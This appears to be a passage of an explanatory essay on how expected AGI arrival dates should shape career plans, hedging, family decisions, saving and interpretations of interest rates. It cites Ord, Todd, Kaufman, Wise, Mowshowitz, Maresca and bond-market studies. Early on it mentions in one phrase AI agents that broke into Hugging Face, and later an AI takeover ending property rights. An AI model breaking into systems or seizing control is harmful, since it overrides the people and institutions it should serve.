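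He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on setting direction, building skills and growing the field, and should leave more of the direct research for later. Money, political influence and supporters were especially worth building up early because people could use them for whatever turned out to matter. But his advice assumed that roughly human-level AI was a long way off. In a survey he cited, the median date for it was 2040 among experts and 2050 among leading AI researchers, which was 25 to 35 years away.

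Ord's decade of preparation ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule, it is now time for more direct work. A shorter wait also leaves less time for growth to compound. A movement that grew by 20% a year would be about 2.5 times as large after five years and over 200 times as large after thirty if growth lasted that long, though Ord expected it to level off well before then. The problem is also easier to see now than it was in 2014, when nobody could study the kind of AI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

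Readers of the Global Priorities Project version gave other reasons to start direct work early. One commenter pointed out that a movement needs some real work to gather around, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk. Doing some research also teaches people things that planning doesn't, and people who wait for the perfect moment might lose interest before it comes.

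Another commenter suggested that if AGI might arrive in ten years but most safety research will happen after twenty, somebody who starts now could do a large share of the work that gets done in time. Someone replied that early researchers take the easiest problems and leave harder ones to those who follow, so there is no overall gain. That seems right only if the others start before AGI arrives. If they don't, the early researcher hasn't taken anything from them.

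### Different advice at different stages of a career

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, applied similar reasoning to careers in a podcast that he recorded in May 2026. He described three scenarios:

- The people at the leading companies are right, and AI can do AI research within a couple of years. More general AGI might follow in 2028, 2029 or 2030.
- The same thing happens more slowly, because of bottlenecks and perhaps slower growth in computing power. AI that can do AI research arrives in the early 2030s.
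- Current methods run out of steam and more computing power becomes too expensive. Progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

Some people argue that you should act as if the fastest scenario were true. The world would be least prepared for it, so help would matter most, and if it proved wrong you could usually change plans later. Todd counters that people can become much more useful over time. A student who has just started college might not graduate before 2029, but after ten years of working their way up in government, they might be 10 or even 100 times better able to help. That could justify accepting a substantial chance of being too late.

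Todd suggests a compromise: aiming for a date somewhat later than the fastest scenario. He describes a person's ability to help as rising over time while the leverage of work on AI falls, and puts the best year where the two curves cross. But the best year depends on how fast each curve is changing, since the crossing point varies with the units used to draw them. Suppose work on AI loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, because more people join the field and because AGI might come first. Another year of training is then worth the wait only if it makes the person more than 25% better at the work, leaving aside anything they would have achieved during the year. A new student could easily improve that much, but an experienced civil servant probably couldn't.

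This supports Todd's advice that younger people should generally lean towards the middle scenario, while established people can focus much more on the fastest one. Qureshi, who interviewed him, points out that a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage. So two friends who agree on every probability may be right to do different things.

People don't always have to choose between training and working. Todd thinks people with ordinary business skills can move within a couple of months into management, hiring or accounting at an organisation that works on AI risk, and that some communications and policy jobs can also be reached quickly. He suggests asking people at these organisations what you could do in the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular role. Working in a field can also be good training for it. 80,000 Hours urged people to start working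 on AI around 2015 or 2016, and Todd says that many who did so now hold senior posts. He spent those years building the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and almost wishes he had followed the advice himself.

### If 2027 passes quietly

In November 2026 Mowshowitz wrote that humanity passing the point of no return during 2027 is realistic, though unlikely. He considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

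The test makes more sense when applied to everything a person or society is relying on. Read literally, it would rule out the five-year course in the table, even though the course has the higher expected value. A government whose only safeguard will be ready in 2031 has a bad plan, however good the safeguard, but a student can sensibly take a course that ends in 2031 if other people are working on the 2027 scenario. The student can also do a little about that scenario, for example by joining a campaign and deciding in advance what news would make them interrupt the course.

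The other half of the test is hardest for people who have put everything into an early date. An advocate who has campaigned only for a pause by next autumn should know what they will do in 2028 if there has been neither a pause nor a catastrophe. They could plan to keep campaigning, provided they still have some savings and credibility.

Working in AI policy can prepare someone for both early and late dates. In ordinary times the work is slow, such as drafting laws, designing standards and building coalitions. In a crisis, governments may want workable proposals within days. When COVID-19 spread in March 2020, plans that specialists had written years before became important, but some people with no special preparation also made a difference because they were in the right place and acted quickly. Someone in AI policy could therefore spend most of the week on slow work while maintaining the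 contacts and spare time needed to respond when an incident gets officials' attention. However, a person who keeps changing course with the news may never finish the slow work. This approach also favours short projects and narrow specialisms that a newcomer can master in about a year over a six-year doctorate.

At the other extreme, some people should arguably work on projects that take decades. Suppose a person can't do anything useful if AGI comes within five years. That scenario then shouldn't affect which plan they choose, even if it is the most likely one, because none of their plans would help in it. They might as well work on something that would help in twenty or fifty years. One candidate is research into enhancing human intelligence. If making AI safe is too hard for people as they are, but not for smarter people, then having those smarter people a year sooner could be worth almost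 as much as having AGI arrive a year later.

Most people can do something that would be useful if advanced AI arrives early. A biologist with a thirty-year project can write to an elected representative about AI as easily as a bus driver can, without giving up the project.

### One person and a whole community

Ord compares ministers deciding how to prepare for AGI to people who live near a volcano when experts disagree about whether it will erupt within a year or in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes too soon to build defences, and it should also start on earthworks to divert the lava in case it has longer. A common suspicion is that hedging gives people an excuse to do nothing, and Ord told Wiblin that ministers may hear "we don't know" as permission to assume whatever date they like. He thinks governments that neglect early dates are making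 a bigger mistake than his colleagues who are overconfident about them.

An individual can check whether they are hedging by listing what they have done because AGI might come early and what they have done because it might come late. If they would have done everything on either list anyway, they are probably carrying on rather than hedging.

Hedging can also leave a person too little time for each plan. Someone who spends one day a week preparing for each of five possible futures may be little use in any of them. If the graduate in the table split their time equally between training and working, the result would at best be halfway between the values of the two plans, and so worse than only training. It would probably be lower still, because half a course may have much less than half the value of a full one.

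For a large group the arithmetic is different, because the first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the next few. Suppose 100 people can choose between emergency work, which helps only in the early world, and slow work, which helps only in the other two. Suppose also that it takes four times as many people to do twice as much good. With a 30% chance of the early world, the group does best if 15 or 16 people choose emergency work and the rest choose slow work. Each of them can still specialise completely. (Household savings are different, because one family bears the whole loss and a first month's rent matters more to it than a tenth.)

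According to Wiblin, Ord would like governments and the safety community to make sure that somebody is preparing for each period in which AI might plausibly arrive, but individuals don't have to prepare for them all. In this arrangement, people who can achieve something now should keep at it. Those with a rare chance to build an institution, or to gain influence over the course of ten years, shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

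Nobody assigns people to projects, so if everyone accepts the same forecast and picks the project that looks best by it, they may all pick the same kind. Even funders who rank projects correctly can make this worse if each funds only the top few. A project that would help in thirty years then gets nothing, even if the first grant for slow work would do more good than the hundredth grant for quick work. People stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders see no good ones to support. So a person choosing between early and late work needs to know what others are already doing, as well as when AGI might arrive.

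Specialising also means that some people will spend years on work that turns out to be useless. Ord thinks the prospect of feeling like a "chump" puts people off slow projects more than it should. If AGI arrives in 2029, the graduate who chose training will have wasted three years, but training was still the better choice given the odds in the table.

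## The case for keeping an ordinary life

Acting urgently and planning for a range of possible AGI arrival dates are both mainly ways to choose work that might affect how AI turns out. Most decisions aren't about that. Whether a couple has a second child, or a retired teacher takes up the cello, doesn't affect when AGI arrives or what it does. Some people who think AGI may well come soon believe they should make such decisions much as they would have otherwise.

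### Where private choices matter

Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of engineered pandemics, set out the main argument in a blog post, *Personal AI Planning* (10 November 2024). He thought AI might bring serious changes within two to five years, and he planned for them at work, where he wanted a comprehensive detection system running soon because AI makes it easier for an attacker to design a pathogen. Outside work, he mostly ignored his forecast. He booked dance gigs a year or more ahead, chose solar panels based on past utility prices, and gave his children "what is essentially preparation for the world of the recent past".

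His defence is that his private choices matter most if AI turns out to be only about as transformative as the internet. If AI becomes extremely capable, he thinks the result will probably be either very good or very bad, and if everyone ends up rich or dead, it will hardly matter how wisely he saved or brought up his children. He therefore makes those choices with the smaller change in mind, although he thinks a bigger one is likely.

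In terms of expected value, what counts is the difference between two private plans, A and B, in each kind of future:

V(A) − V(B) = P(ruin) × D(ruin) + P(abundance) × D(abundance) + P(ordinary) × D(ordinary)

If plans A and B do equally well under both ruin and abundance, A is the better plan whenever it does better in an ordinary future, whether that future has a probability of 80% or 8%.

But D is rarely zero, because most plans for the future require some sacrifice now, and people make that sacrifice in every world. If the benefit arrives only in ordinary futures, the sacrifice is worthwhile when P(ordinary) × benefit > sacrifice. If only the late world, with its 30% probability, counts as ordinary, the benefit has to be more than 3.3 times the sacrifice. In the forum discussion *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, one person who grinds their teeth described this sort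 of choice. A mouth guard would be uncomfortable every night and would prevent damage years later, and short timelines tipped the decision against getting one.

Kaufman's argument works well for ordinary choices that require little sacrifice or are pleasant now, and less well for large sacrifices with distant rewards. His exceptions mostly fit this pattern. He would think hard about career advice if his children were older, and might have children earlier or later than he otherwise would. He leans slightly towards putting up with wrist trouble over accepting discomfort now for a long-term improvement, because medicine may soon get much better. He would also avoid locking money up, and suspects his solar panels may have been a mistake.

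### Reasons for not burning bridges

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) adds that an ordinary life has benefits now as well as later. Mowshowitz thought AGI would very likely wipe out everything of value if people built it reasonably soon, but he also thought it might not come for a long time. His central claim is that "Normal Life is Worth Living" even for someone who thinks doom is near and very probable.

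Someone who hasn't prepared for a normal future will feel stressed as it approaches, and so will the people who love them. Colleagues may stop taking that person seriously, and a mistake may be harder to admit if admitting it means facing ruin. There also isn't much to gain, because people are bad at making themselves happier now by sacrificing their future. Mowshowitz thinks living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a month, or perhaps a year, but then feels empty. He would do a few treasured things sooner and leave the rest of life unchanged. He especially warns against burning bridges to satisfy critics who ask why you haven't.

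He cites the RAND Corporation staff who planned American nuclear strategy and didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He allows that this may not have been crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. He is more critical of religious groups that expected Judgment Day on a particular date, because they often made poor decisions even by the standards of their own beliefs.

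Part of this advice is dated. In 2023 the most extreme forecasts Mowshowitz had seen put doom within the decade, which left plenty of time for people to suffer the consequences of reckless living. The warning that fun wears off after about a year would have little force for someone sure that only a year remained, but hardly anyone is sure. Christiano's estimate still leaves about two chances in three that a year passes without superintelligence. Mowshowitz seems to have followed his own advice. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* (2026), which summarises Business Insider interviews, gives his estimate of the chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime as about 70%, with much of the risk in the next two to twenty years. He still plans for retirement, partly for his family's peace of mind.

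### How people with short timelines say they live

The discussion in which the mouth guard came up dates from around 2022, and the person who started it was thinking of AI that would transform the world in about twenty years. Most of the changes people described were modest. One person asked out their crushes, and another was planning a trip to Thailand after years of putting it off. A programmer who had lived very frugally to retire early began to spend more. But some people changed direction, including a particle physicist who was moving into AI alignment.

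One reply supports Mowshowitz's point about how soon the downsides appear. Its writer had decided that looking after their long-term health was no longer worthwhile, but then found that eating too much unhealthy food made them feel worse straight away.

In February 2025, the three people who answered CyrilB mostly described carrying on. VictorW thought "99% business as usual" would be good enough for most people for several years. Graf, the university teacher, loved his job and felt there was nothing more he had to do before he died. Someone in another discussion, *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, found it much harder and compared it to a terminal diagnosis. Antidepressants had helped, and this person now threw more parties with loved ones and had moved their career towards AI.

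These are self-selected anecdotes, and nobody checked them. People who never think about AI don't answer such questions, and people whose drastic decisions went badly may not want to. Most of the people who replied in 2022 also thought they had ten or twenty years, so their replies are a poor guide to how someone who expects two years lives.

### Having children

Kaufman's argument doesn't settle whether to have a child, because a child's life has value whether or not the world ends early. The decision has to depend on whether that life would be good for the child and the parents, however long it lasts.

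Under the illustrative split, a couple who conceive now face a 30% chance that AGI arrives before their child is about two and a quarter, and a 70% chance that it arrives before the child is fourteen and a quarter. The child's risk of dying from AGI is lower, because its arrival may not lead to catastrophe. If one arrival in three did, the corresponding risks would be 10% and about 23%.

In *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024), Julia Wise, who is married to Kaufman, considers whether having a child is fair to the child. She thinks it is better to live a reasonably happy life that gets cut short than never to be born. Children seem to have a pretty good time from about the age of one, she writes, so even five or ten years would be very worthwhile. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. Some philosophers deny that anyone can benefit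 from being created. They could still accept Wise's reasoning as a defense against the charge that parents would wrong the child, but not as a reason to have one.

Wise assumes that the worst case is death. She admits that she hasn't properly thought through futures worse than death, and advises undecided people to think about them more. Such futures are a more serious objection than a short life for someone who gives them a substantial probability.

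A would-be parent who started the discussion *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* feared that they would mourn their children from the first day, and that a happy childhood without a future would be false. The parent of a toddler disagreed, remembering a happy childhood of books and games with no thought of the future. One commenter compared AI to smallpox, which didn't stop people having families when many children died young. Another replied that smallpox killed some children and spared others, whereas AI might kill them all at once. That difference matters to parents who hope that at least one child will outlive them, but it doesn't affect whether any one child's life is worth living.

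The case against having a child is stronger when it concerns the parents' time. A person who had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, was having a child that year but saw one solid reason to hold back. Most parents accept the exhaustion of the first years because it passes, they argued, but someone who puts a lot of weight on disaster within two years might not want to spend that time pregnant or with an infant. Another participant in the same discussion had given up on a second child after their probability for 2040 rose from 30% to over 70%. They were working to reduce the risk and thought a child would get in the way.

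Wise accepts that some people will put their work first and that others will put their families first, even if their work suffers somewhat. But she thinks treating childlessness as a sign of dedication would be corrosive for a field. Mowshowitz, who strongly recommends having children, says he can think of only a very small number of people whose work on AI makes it unclear whether they should. For everyone else, work on AI is little reason to remain childless.

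When to have children is a separate decision from whether to have them. Kaufman mentions that children conceived a few years from now might benefit from embryo selection or genome editing, but he also asks how he would feel if he never became a parent. The participant who gave up on a second child thought people who want children should have them sooner, because the rewards grow with time and older children would need less attention during a period of rapid change. A couple aged thirty can wait three years to see whether AI arrives early, but a couple aged forty may no longer be able to have children by then.

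Some people who know the risks of AI have still chosen to have children. In Vox's *How AI will shape our children's future* (2023), a journalist expecting her third child within days wrote that AI was the one thing that filled her with apprehension. She still didn't think it was wrong to have children, just as she didn't think it had been wrong in 1960, when the threat of nuclear war was greater. In Briefly's *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts*, a digest of a Business Insider article, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, calls this "a great time to have a kid". She has an interest in sounding optimistic, but she is also talking about her own family.

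Many people outside the field share this fear. Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI* (2026), which relays a CNN report on mothers, cites polling in which 64% of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become a serious threat to human survival. People may partly pick up such fear from one another. *Artificial intelligence faces a fertility test* describes research by economists Christos Makridis and Clara Piano on more than 140 countries. They found that fertility tended to rise in a country when people in countries with close Facebook ties to it became more optimistic. The study wasn't about AI, but it gives would-be parents a reason to ask whether they have changed their estimate of the risk or only absorbed other people's mood.

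People who already have children face smaller choices. Wise compares her family to one in 1750 that is training a child as a blacksmith just before the factories come. The factories took a long time to replace blacksmiths, so stopping the training in 1750 would have been a mistake. Her children go to school, but they also travel more, even if they miss some school, and the family got kittens.

### Between ruin and abundance

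The weakest part of Kaufman's argument is the assumption that very capable AI leads to one extreme or the other. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (jefftk, 2026), his rough odds for 2028 are about 10% for futures that go very badly, 10% for really good ones, 35% for "weird futures" in which people are alive but things aren't clearly good, and 45% for a world that hasn't changed substantially. He asks readers not to put much weight on these numbers, but they make the middle ground more likely than the two extremes combined.

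Private choices could matter a great deal if AI put someone out of work for ten years and the state gave little help. How they fared would depend partly on whether they had savings, family nearby or the right to live in a richer country. Property might also determine who keeps any influence under the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Planning for the world where private choices matter supports an ordinary life only if that world is fairly ordinary. A newly qualified doctor in India, writing in the 2022 discussion, reasoned much as Kaufman does but reached very different conclusions. He expected AGI either to fix everything or to kill everyone, so he planned for the slower path he thought less likely. On that path he feared years of mass unemployment in a country that couldn't afford to support its people. He therefore leaned away from radiology and surgery towards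 fields such as psychiatry, where patients want human contact, and hoped to become a citizen of a richer country within seven years.

Kaufman considers a future that is quite bad but short of extinction, and calls it his family's largest financial risk. He doubts that saving moderately more would make much difference. This is plausible for a couple who own most of a house and have about a million dollars besides, but less convincing for a family with two months' rent in savings.

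Some private choices would still matter in a future of abundance. If that future includes much better medicine, surviving to reach it matters a great deal. One person in the 2022 discussion had stopped caring about the risk of dying in a car crash because they no longer expected a long life. Someone who sees even a modest chance of a very long life has more reason than usual to wear a seat belt.

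The argument also doesn't cover altruistic work. A parent's prudence may be useless in a catastrophe, but that is the case in which work to prevent the catastrophe is worth most. Kaufman and Wise had given away half their income since 2014, and in 2025 they drew on savings to give 81%. Kaufman reasons from the same three futures as before. If things go badly, they will wish they had done more; if things go well, they won't need the money; and he now thinks a basically normal world is becoming unlikely. That last probability didn't matter in the simple version of his argument, but it does here because the money has another use.

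The rest of their life has changed much less. They live in the same house and share a nanny with a former housemate. When a commenter on the forum copy of *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* asked about moving to New Zealand or Australia in case of a pandemic, Kaufman replied that he could do his work best from Boston. He added that he would probably stay even without the work, because he likes living in the city and moving would help in only a small fraction of the bad futures.

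### Denial and the charge of inconsistency

A person who keeps an ordinary life for these reasons may look like someone who refuses to think about AI. Mowshowitz says many people suppress the information and live as though the risk didn't exist. He thinks there are much worse responses, but that this one leaves undone something of value to them and to the world. Kaufman, by contrast, has identified which of his choices the forecast affects. Wise quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote of the atomic bomb, "let that bomb when it comes find us doing sensible and human things". She adds that the passage doesn't do justice to trying to prevent the disaster.

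A less friendly explanation is that people who warn about AI don't believe what they say. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom on a computer science professor who told a festival audience that there was a 99% chance of extinction within about ten years. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he saved for his children's education or for retirement. The professor avoided the questions, partly, Bloom suspects, because he saw where they were leading.

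The charge of inconsistency has some force against people who put the chance that the world will end within ten years at 99%. For them, a sacrifice that brings benefits only after twenty years would have to return about a hundred times what they gave up. But most people with short timelines claim a much lower chance. Someone who puts it at 30% can consistently pay for a child's education and campaign for a pause in AI development. Mowshowitz complains that critics treat "the world might end" as though it meant "the world will end", and then take ordinary behaviour as a reason to ignore the possibility. The time period also matters. Mint reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of extinction at 99.9% unless humanity changes course, yet saves for retirement. His figure covers a century, so he could hold it and still expect to reach old age.

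Critics sometimes ask why people who expect AI to kill everyone soon don't borrow heavily and spend the money first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer this in *What does it do to your daily life*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that no bank would lend to people who said they expected to be dead before repayment was due, and that they aren't willing to lie to get a loan.

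Some people live by their forecasts. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks extinction within ten years is more likely than not and hasn't paid into his retirement account for about a decade. David Krueger, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Evitable, has turned down well-paid jobs in the industry and chosen not to have children, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*. Their choices are evidence that they believe their forecasts, but not that the forecasts are right.

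Bloom's question is more useful when people ask it of themselves. Someone who puts the chance at 30% could ask what they would do differently if it were 1%. Kaufman could answer that he would give less away and might spend more on the house. Someone who would change nothing, despite having some time or money to spare, may be ignoring the forecast rather than allowing for it.

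## Saving, spending and earning before automation

Two people who both expect AI to automate most work within ten years can draw opposite conclusions about saving if they disagree about what savings will be worth afterwards. One saves as much as possible, because wages may collapse while shares and other property keep their value. The other sees little point in a pension, because by the time it pays out everyone may be dead, or so rich that it makes no difference.

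### Why savings might matter more

Economists distinguish labour (people's work) from capital, which includes factories, data centres, software and the money to buy them. Today even an investor with a lot of capital has to find talented people and persuade them to help. Such people are rare, outsiders struggle to recognise them, and many care about things other than pay. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX has far outperformed it.

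If AI could do those people's work, an investor could run as many copies of the best system as they could afford. Money would buy results more reliably than it does now, and people with only their work to sell would have little bargaining power. Someone who already owned enough shares might live off them, but someone who had counted on a salary until 67 would need help from relatives or the state.

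Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people who reach AGI with little saved could lose their jobs and be unable to support themselves. They think a much larger share of income may go to the owners of capital even if many well-paid jobs survive.

### The fear of a permanent underclass

Some people fear that this gap would never close. Today, a person without money can occasionally get rich by starting a company or becoming very good at something. If AI did both better than people, the families who owned capital when it arrived might always remain the richest, with everyone else in a "permanent underclass".

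In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel suggest how the gap could keep growing. Following the economist Thomas Piketty, they observe that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings, partly because large funds can hire better managers. They expect that, under full automation, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors will eventually own almost everything.

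Keeping one's place in society is an odd reason for an ordinary worker to save more. Suppose a worker has $50,000 earning 5% a year and a large fund has $50 million earning 8%. The fund starts out 1,000 times as rich as the worker and is about 2,300 times as rich after thirty years. If the worker had started with $100,000, the fund would still end up over 1,100 times as rich. But the doubled savings would pay for twice as many months of food and rent, so protection against poverty is a better reason to save.

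If AI makes the world rich enough, people may not need much savings to avoid poverty. If American billionaires gave away 1% of their wealth, that wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold for the gift to come to $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take about sixteen years if their wealth doubled every year. It might happen, but a family with two months' rent in the bank can't wait that long. Governments may also help only their own citizens, and a comfortable income from the state wouldn't restore the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

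People who save enough may still lose their savings. *Keeping capital is the challenge* argues that capital will probably matter more after AGI, but that existing savings will hold their value only if reliable information remains available. An investor who can't tell genuine company accounts from forged ones, for instance, can't invest safely. Governments might also tax or seize wealth, and an AI takeover could end property rights.

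Some people who expect capital to become all-important still don't want anyone to take a job in finance for that reason. They think the years before AGI may be the last in which a person without money can change society, and that getting rich would be a poor use of those years.

### If everyone saves at once

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models what happens when all households see this coming. His households work, save and expect transformative AI at an uncertain date. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI takes over all human labour. The income from that labour goes to whoever controls the AI, and richer households control more of it:

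household's share of AI labour = k^λ ÷ (sum of k^λ over all households)

Here k is the household's wealth when AI arrives, and λ sets how strongly wealth affects each household's share. In an economy of two households, one with 2 units of wealth and the other with 1, each gets half if λ is 0. The richer household gets two-thirds if λ is 1 and four-fifths if λ is 2.

For any λ above 0, the prospect of AI changes behaviour long before it arrives:

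1. A household that saves more earns the usual return and also has a claim on a larger share of the future AI income.
2. This extra reward, which Maresca calls a strategic premium, rises with λ, with the chance that AI arrives soon and with the value of the wages at stake.
3. Households therefore save more and build up more capital, which lowers the return on each unit of it.
4. A household that lends its money out gives up capital that would have brought it a share of the AI income. It will lend only at a high interest rate, so interest rates go up even as the return on capital goes down.
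5. Since every household has saved the same amount, nobody's share has changed. They have all gone without things for nothing.

Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. He takes his arrival dates either from forecasts by Ajeya Cotra or from Metaculus, a forecasting website whose users gave more weight to early dates. The table shows the interest rates in the first year.

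| Forecast | Length of loan | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1 year | 3.05% | 9.85% |
| Cotra | 30 years | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 1 year | 3.07% | 16.34% |
| Metaculus | 30 years | 5.66% | 12.47% |

Raising λ further has much less effect. Even when it is 4, the one-year rates are only 10.87% and 18.51%.

When λ is 1, households start by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces. When λ is 0, their saving is negative for the first five to twelve years, because they expect to be much richer later and run down their capital. The same forecast can therefore justify saving hard if AI income goes to people who already have wealth, or spending if everyone will get a share anyway.

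Maresca admits that an 80% saving rate is extreme and expects real households to react less. He also assumes the formula for dividing up AI labour instead of deriving it from how markets or politics work, and he leaves out catastrophe. For someone deciding what to do, the most important difference from real life is probably that his households all start with the same wealth and believe the same forecast. Nobody gets ahead in the model because everybody saves, but if only a few people expect automation, they could gain on their neighbours by saving more.

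Poor households might gain almost nothing, though. Suppose λ is 4 and a household with 1 unit of wealth is competing with one that has 10. Doubling its wealth would raise the poorer household's share of AI labour from about 0.01% to 0.16%. It might still have good reason to save, but only for the savings themselves.

### If savings stop mattering

The case against saving is that the risk that savings will stop mattering can cancel out their growth. Suppose savings earn 5% a year after inflation, and each year there is a 5% chance that they permanently stop mattering, because of catastrophe or abundance. After thirty years, 1 unit grows to 1.05^30, or 4.32, but the chance that it still matters is 0.95^30, or about 21%. Its expected worth is therefore (1.05 × 0.95)^30, or 0.93, slightly less than its worth today.

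How long the person waits hardly matters here, because growth and risk almost cancel out each year. After ten years the expected worth is 0.98. The two rates matter much more. After thirty years, the unit's expected worth is 2.36 if the yearly risk is 2%, but 0.39 if the risk stays at 5% and savings earn only 2%.

Saving may be the better choice even if a saved unit has an expected worth of only 0.93. People usually save for retirement because they expect to have less income then, so a unit should do them more good then than it would now. If it does twice as much good, its expected worth is 1.86.

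The example also assumes that savings never matter after AI transforms the world, which is the very thing people disagree about. Suppose instead that the 5% is the yearly chance that AI automates most work. The chance of this happening within thirty years is about 79%. Let q be the fraction of those automated worlds in which savings can still buy things. Let k be how much good a unit does there compared with an ordinary retirement. It could be well above 1 for someone with no wages and no state pension. If savings grow at the same rate in every world, then:

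expected worth = 4.32 × (0.215 + 0.785 × q × k)

If q is 0, the answer is still 0.93. If savings keep their value in a quarter of automated worlds and do twice as much good there, the answer is 2.62. Saving beats spending even if k is only 1 and savings keep their value in one automated world in forty. This is partly because 0.93 was already so close to 1, but it also shows that the case against saving depends heavily on being nearly certain that money will be useless.

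By the same formula, shorter timelines raise the expected value of savings if q × k is greater than 1 and lower it if q × k is less than 1. Someone who thinks savings have a one-in-four chance of surviving automation should save more because of AI only if each unit that survives would do more than four times as much good as it would in an ordinary retirement.

Researchers with short AI timelines make different choices about their pensions. Soares no longer pays into his, while Mowshowitz and Yampolskiy still save. These few cases don't show how a large population would behave.

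Fear of nuclear war offers a rough precedent. In the 1980s the economist Joel Slemrod compared the American saving rate with the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists uses to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. He later compared saving rates across countries with the share of people who told pollsters they expected a world war. Both times he found that greater fear went with less saving. But the clock moves rarely and reflects the views of experts, not savers. Countries also differ in taxes, pensions and age structure, so it is hard to know how much of the difference in saving came from fear.

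### What interest rates should reveal

If many people saved less because of AI, interest rates should rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this should happen whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill them. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, while those who expect to be dead have no reason to save. In both cases fewer people are willing to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

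A textbook formula called the Ramsey rule puts this into numbers:

r = ρ + δ + η × g

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, η is 1, growth is 2% and there is no extinction risk, r is 3%. It rises to 11% if people expect growth of 10%, or to 8% if growth stays at 2% but the yearly risk of extinction is 5%.

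Chow and colleagues support this with data from inflation-linked bonds in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. They found similar results using thirty years of inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. They think share prices are a less useful guide, because faster growth should raise company profits but higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today. A risk of extinction also lowers share prices.

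In the forum post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates on thirty- to fifty-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Someone with short timelines who accepts this argument has to believe that the bond market is wrong.

However, the argument treats the economy as one person who gets richer when the economy grows. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth isn't really one thing. A radiologist who expects average income to triple while her own salary disappears has good reason to save rather than borrow.

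A later paper by Maresca takes this into account and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from his first. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes its summary. In this model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero. The newsletter Blockworks explains that workers who live on wages and can't invest in risky capital save desperately as automation approaches. They put all their money into safe assets, which pushes safe interest rates down.

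In the same model, the extra return that shares pay over safe loans grows from 6% to more than 20%. At 20% a year, an investment would grow to about 6.2 times its original value in ten years, while money in a savings account paying almost nothing would hardly grow. People's choice of investments could therefore matter more than how much they save. But shares earn that much extra on average only because they are risky, and a worker who has to sell after a crash may not earn that average.

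### What bond markets have done

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi looked at how interest rates moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released new AI models. Rates on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

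Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier or later. Most of the fall in rates came around the 17 releases when it moved earlier, and rates didn't change significantly around the 13 when it moved later. To see whether the pattern could be chance, they compared it with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. The result for all 30 releases holds up over the fifteen trading days either side of a release, but is weaker over thirty.

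So good news about AI seems to lower interest rates, whereas Chow and colleagues' argument suggests it should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi offer several explanations. Investors may have become more pessimistic about consumption growth, or may now think extinction or extreme abundance less likely. Wealth may also be moving to people who save more, or leaving behind the households that buy safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* favors another of their explanations, that AI-driven growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. It isn't clear from the data which explanation is right, though Andrews and Farboodi think the results suggest that investors take transformative AI seriously.

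Real interest rates have nonetheless risen overall. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the natural rate, which is the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of the US natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But the changes in the three days around each piece of AI news added up to a fall of between 0.23 and 0.35 points. News about government spending and taxes explained about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, from the large investment manager PIMCO, describes the same pattern using 43 release days since January 2023.

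Other events also move real rates. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* points to big jumps after the US announced its "Liberation Day" tariffs and after the war between the US and Iran began.

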